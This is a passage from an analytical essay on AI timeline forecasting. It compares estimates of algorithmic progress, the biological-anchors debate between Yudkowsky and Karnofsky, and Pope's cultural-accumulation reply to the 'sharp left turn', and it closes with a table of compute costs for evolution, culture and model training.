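In an online exchange with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one participant raised their estimate of this *catch-up* progress from 3× a year to between 10× and about 30×. The participant thought the old figure was too low because it covered only pre-training.

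Differences in the annual rate compound quickly. Over five years, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 240 if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, about 7,800 if the yearly factor is 6, and about a million if it is 16.

Much of the catch-up rate probably comes from distillation and other data produced by stronger models. It therefore measures how quickly the cost of re-acquiring an ability falls, and is weak evidence of how quickly the cost of first discovering one falls.

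Byrnes argues that even the factor of three is misleading. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design is ten times larger in large models than in small ones. If developers switch to transformers and then only build larger models, Epoch AI's method will record another tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithm hasn't changed since the switch. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and a correction to the balance of weights and data, add up to less than a factor of ten. That is about 30% a year, the same rate that Alexander blames for Cotra's late dates.

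The two judgements are compatible because Byrnes leaves out better data, longer contexts and reinforcement learning. A forecaster has to include these because they also make abilities attainable. But if they partly depend on stronger models or paid experts, the forecaster also has to include the cost of those models and experts.

### Whether nature's spending is relevant

If better methods can reduce the computation needed for an ability several hundredfold, the amount nature used may be a poor guide to how much an engineer will need. This was Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to Cotra's approach in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI when supercomputers reached that speed, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it by then without leading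 to strong AI.

One explanation of Moravec's mistake is that he counted the computation needed to run a mind but forgot the computation needed to create one. Yudkowsky replies that adding up the computation in a childhood or in all of evolution repeats the mistake, because "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains and future machines use computation.

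He does point to one known difference between brains and chips. A chip can take a billion steps in a row every second, while neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second. A brain can therefore take only about 100 steps in a row in the time it needs to recognize something, and it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast serial machine can imitate slow parallel ones with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks may take a brain far more operations than a well-programmed chip.

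Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the report, defended it as a way to set limits on AI timelines. He had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that this was its main use. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that he would take an anchor based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use grew, and if machines had reached insect-like abilities at about the power use of an insect. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting such conditions. He also expects human engineers to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the amount that was enough for evolution should be enough for them.

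*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* makes almost the same assumption, that AI companies will not be much worse than nature at turning computation into intelligence, so it leaves out algorithmic progress. The assumption is most plausible for companies that already have the computation and have learned to use it, but nobody knows how well the methods of 2020 would have used a million times more computation than was available then.

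Yudkowsky replies that a limit of this kind assumes the method works at all. In 2021, he expected that scaling up the exact design of GPT-3 would soon stop helping, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, but they also use reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so their success doesn't show what scale alone would have achieved.

Yudkowsky has the better argument against using the anchors as a best guess. Algorithms improve so quickly that no constant of nature can predict the computation needed for a fixed ability. This objection doesn't apply to Karnofsky's upper limit, because better methods can only lower the requirement. But the limit is very loose, and it holds only if engineers can reproduce whatever evolution got from its environment and from luck.

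### How much of the rise was due to culture

Yudkowsky and others have also used human evolution as evidence that a small improvement in brain design can produce an enormous increase in ability. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size after the split from chimpanzees, and humans eventually went to the Moon. In 2022, Nate Soares predicted a similar jump in AI ability, which he called the *sharp left turn*.

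Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, offered a different explanation for the sudden rise in human ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In most species, each animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and selection adds only a little to the genome. He argued that once people could pass on most of what they learned, knowledge built up over generations, and ability rose much faster than brains were changing.

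In a simple model, each generation receives a fraction f of what the previous generation knew and learns another 100 units for itself. Individuals never get better at learning alone, and knowledge levels off at 100/(1 − f) units. That is 100 units if nothing is passed on, 200 if half is, 1,000 if 90% is, and 10,000 if 99% is.

Pope concludes that AI developers shouldn't expect the same jump. Their models already train on humanity's accumulated writing, and developers can carry data and methods over from one model to the next, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. He allows that progress could speed up in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research.

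In the same model, a small change in the brain that raises f from 90% to 99% multiplies knowledge by ten. A possible reply is that culture produced the rise, while a modest genetic change made the culture possible. Chimpanzees raised in human homes had access to human culture but took in very little of it. Pope's explanation and the one he rejects are therefore more compatible than they appear, and both fit a small gain in selected genetic information.

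Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that AI systems might find their own new ways to accumulate and share what they learn, which could produce a jump for the same reason that culture did. In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes pointed out that transmission can't explain where the knowledge came from. Humanity developed language, science and industry with no teacher to copy, so people must also be able to generate new ideas and recognize the good ones. A model that learns from human text gains the results of that ability, but not necessarily the ability itself.

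Pope's account is strongest for the last 50,000 years, when technology changed enormously and brains did not grow. It is weaker for the preceding millions of years, when brains and toolmaking developed together and each may have driven the other. If the account is right and most of the learning in the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP was lost when the animals died, a learner that keeps what it learns might need far less compute.

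### Putting the routes side by side

Culture can go on the FLOP scale too. People have lived a combined 2 to 4 trillion years since about 190,000 BCE, which amounts to about 10^35 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP per second. That is 200 million times the estimate for Grok 4 and a millionth of the evolution anchor. It is also more than the 2 × 10^33 FLOP for the human line since the split from chimpanzees, because that figure assumes only 10,000 people at a time.

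These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some computation and time twice. A person's 10^24 FLOP is part of the 10^35 for all people, and years at school are part of years of life. Shared costs cause a similar problem. DeepSeek distilled six models from R1, and charging each of them the full $5.9 million behind R1 would count that spending as about $35 million. But if they were charged nothing, the estimate would ignore that they needed R1 as a teacher.

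Double counting also affects estimates of the rate of progress. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys chips that do faster, less precise arithmetic and adapts its training to use them, which lowers the price by a factor of 1.3. If one analyst records this as better hardware and another as a better algorithm, multiplying their figures gives 1.69 instead of 1.3.

First discovery and re-acquisition need separate rows because the time an ability takes can differ greatly between them. A pupil spends 750 hours on arithmetic, but the number system took millennia to develop, so an average of the two would describe neither.

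| Route | Who paid | Unit | Estimate | Inherited | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First discovery: evolution of nervous systems | All animals since the first neurons | FLOP | 10^41 | Cells, bodies and an environment | Any correction for luck |
| First discovery: human evolution since the split from chimpanzees | An effective population of 10,000 | Lives | 2.6 billion | An ape's genome and brain | The rest of the real population |
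| First discovery: human culture | Everyone since about 190,000 BCE | Years of life | 2 to 4 trillion, as a loose upper limit | Evolved brains and the first stone tools | The share of this time that went into discovery |
| First discovery: playing Go by self-play | DeepMind | Games | 29 million | The rules and the network's design | Simulated moves and earlier designs |
| Re-acquisition: growing up | One person | FLOP | 10^24 | An evolved brain and a culture | The work of parents and teachers |
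| Re-acquisition: arithmetic up to long division | One pupil | Hours | 750 | Language and the number system | The teacher's time, and pupils who never master it |
| Re-acquisition: pre-training Qwen3 | Alibaba | Tokens | 36 trillion | Human writing and earlier methods | The work of producing the text |
| Mostly re-acquisition: training Grok 4 | xAI | FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | Human writing and earlier methods | Failed experiments and earlier models |
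| Re-acquisition: distillation from R1 | DeepSeek | Examples | 800,000 | R1's solutions and a pre-trained student | The training of both models before distillation |
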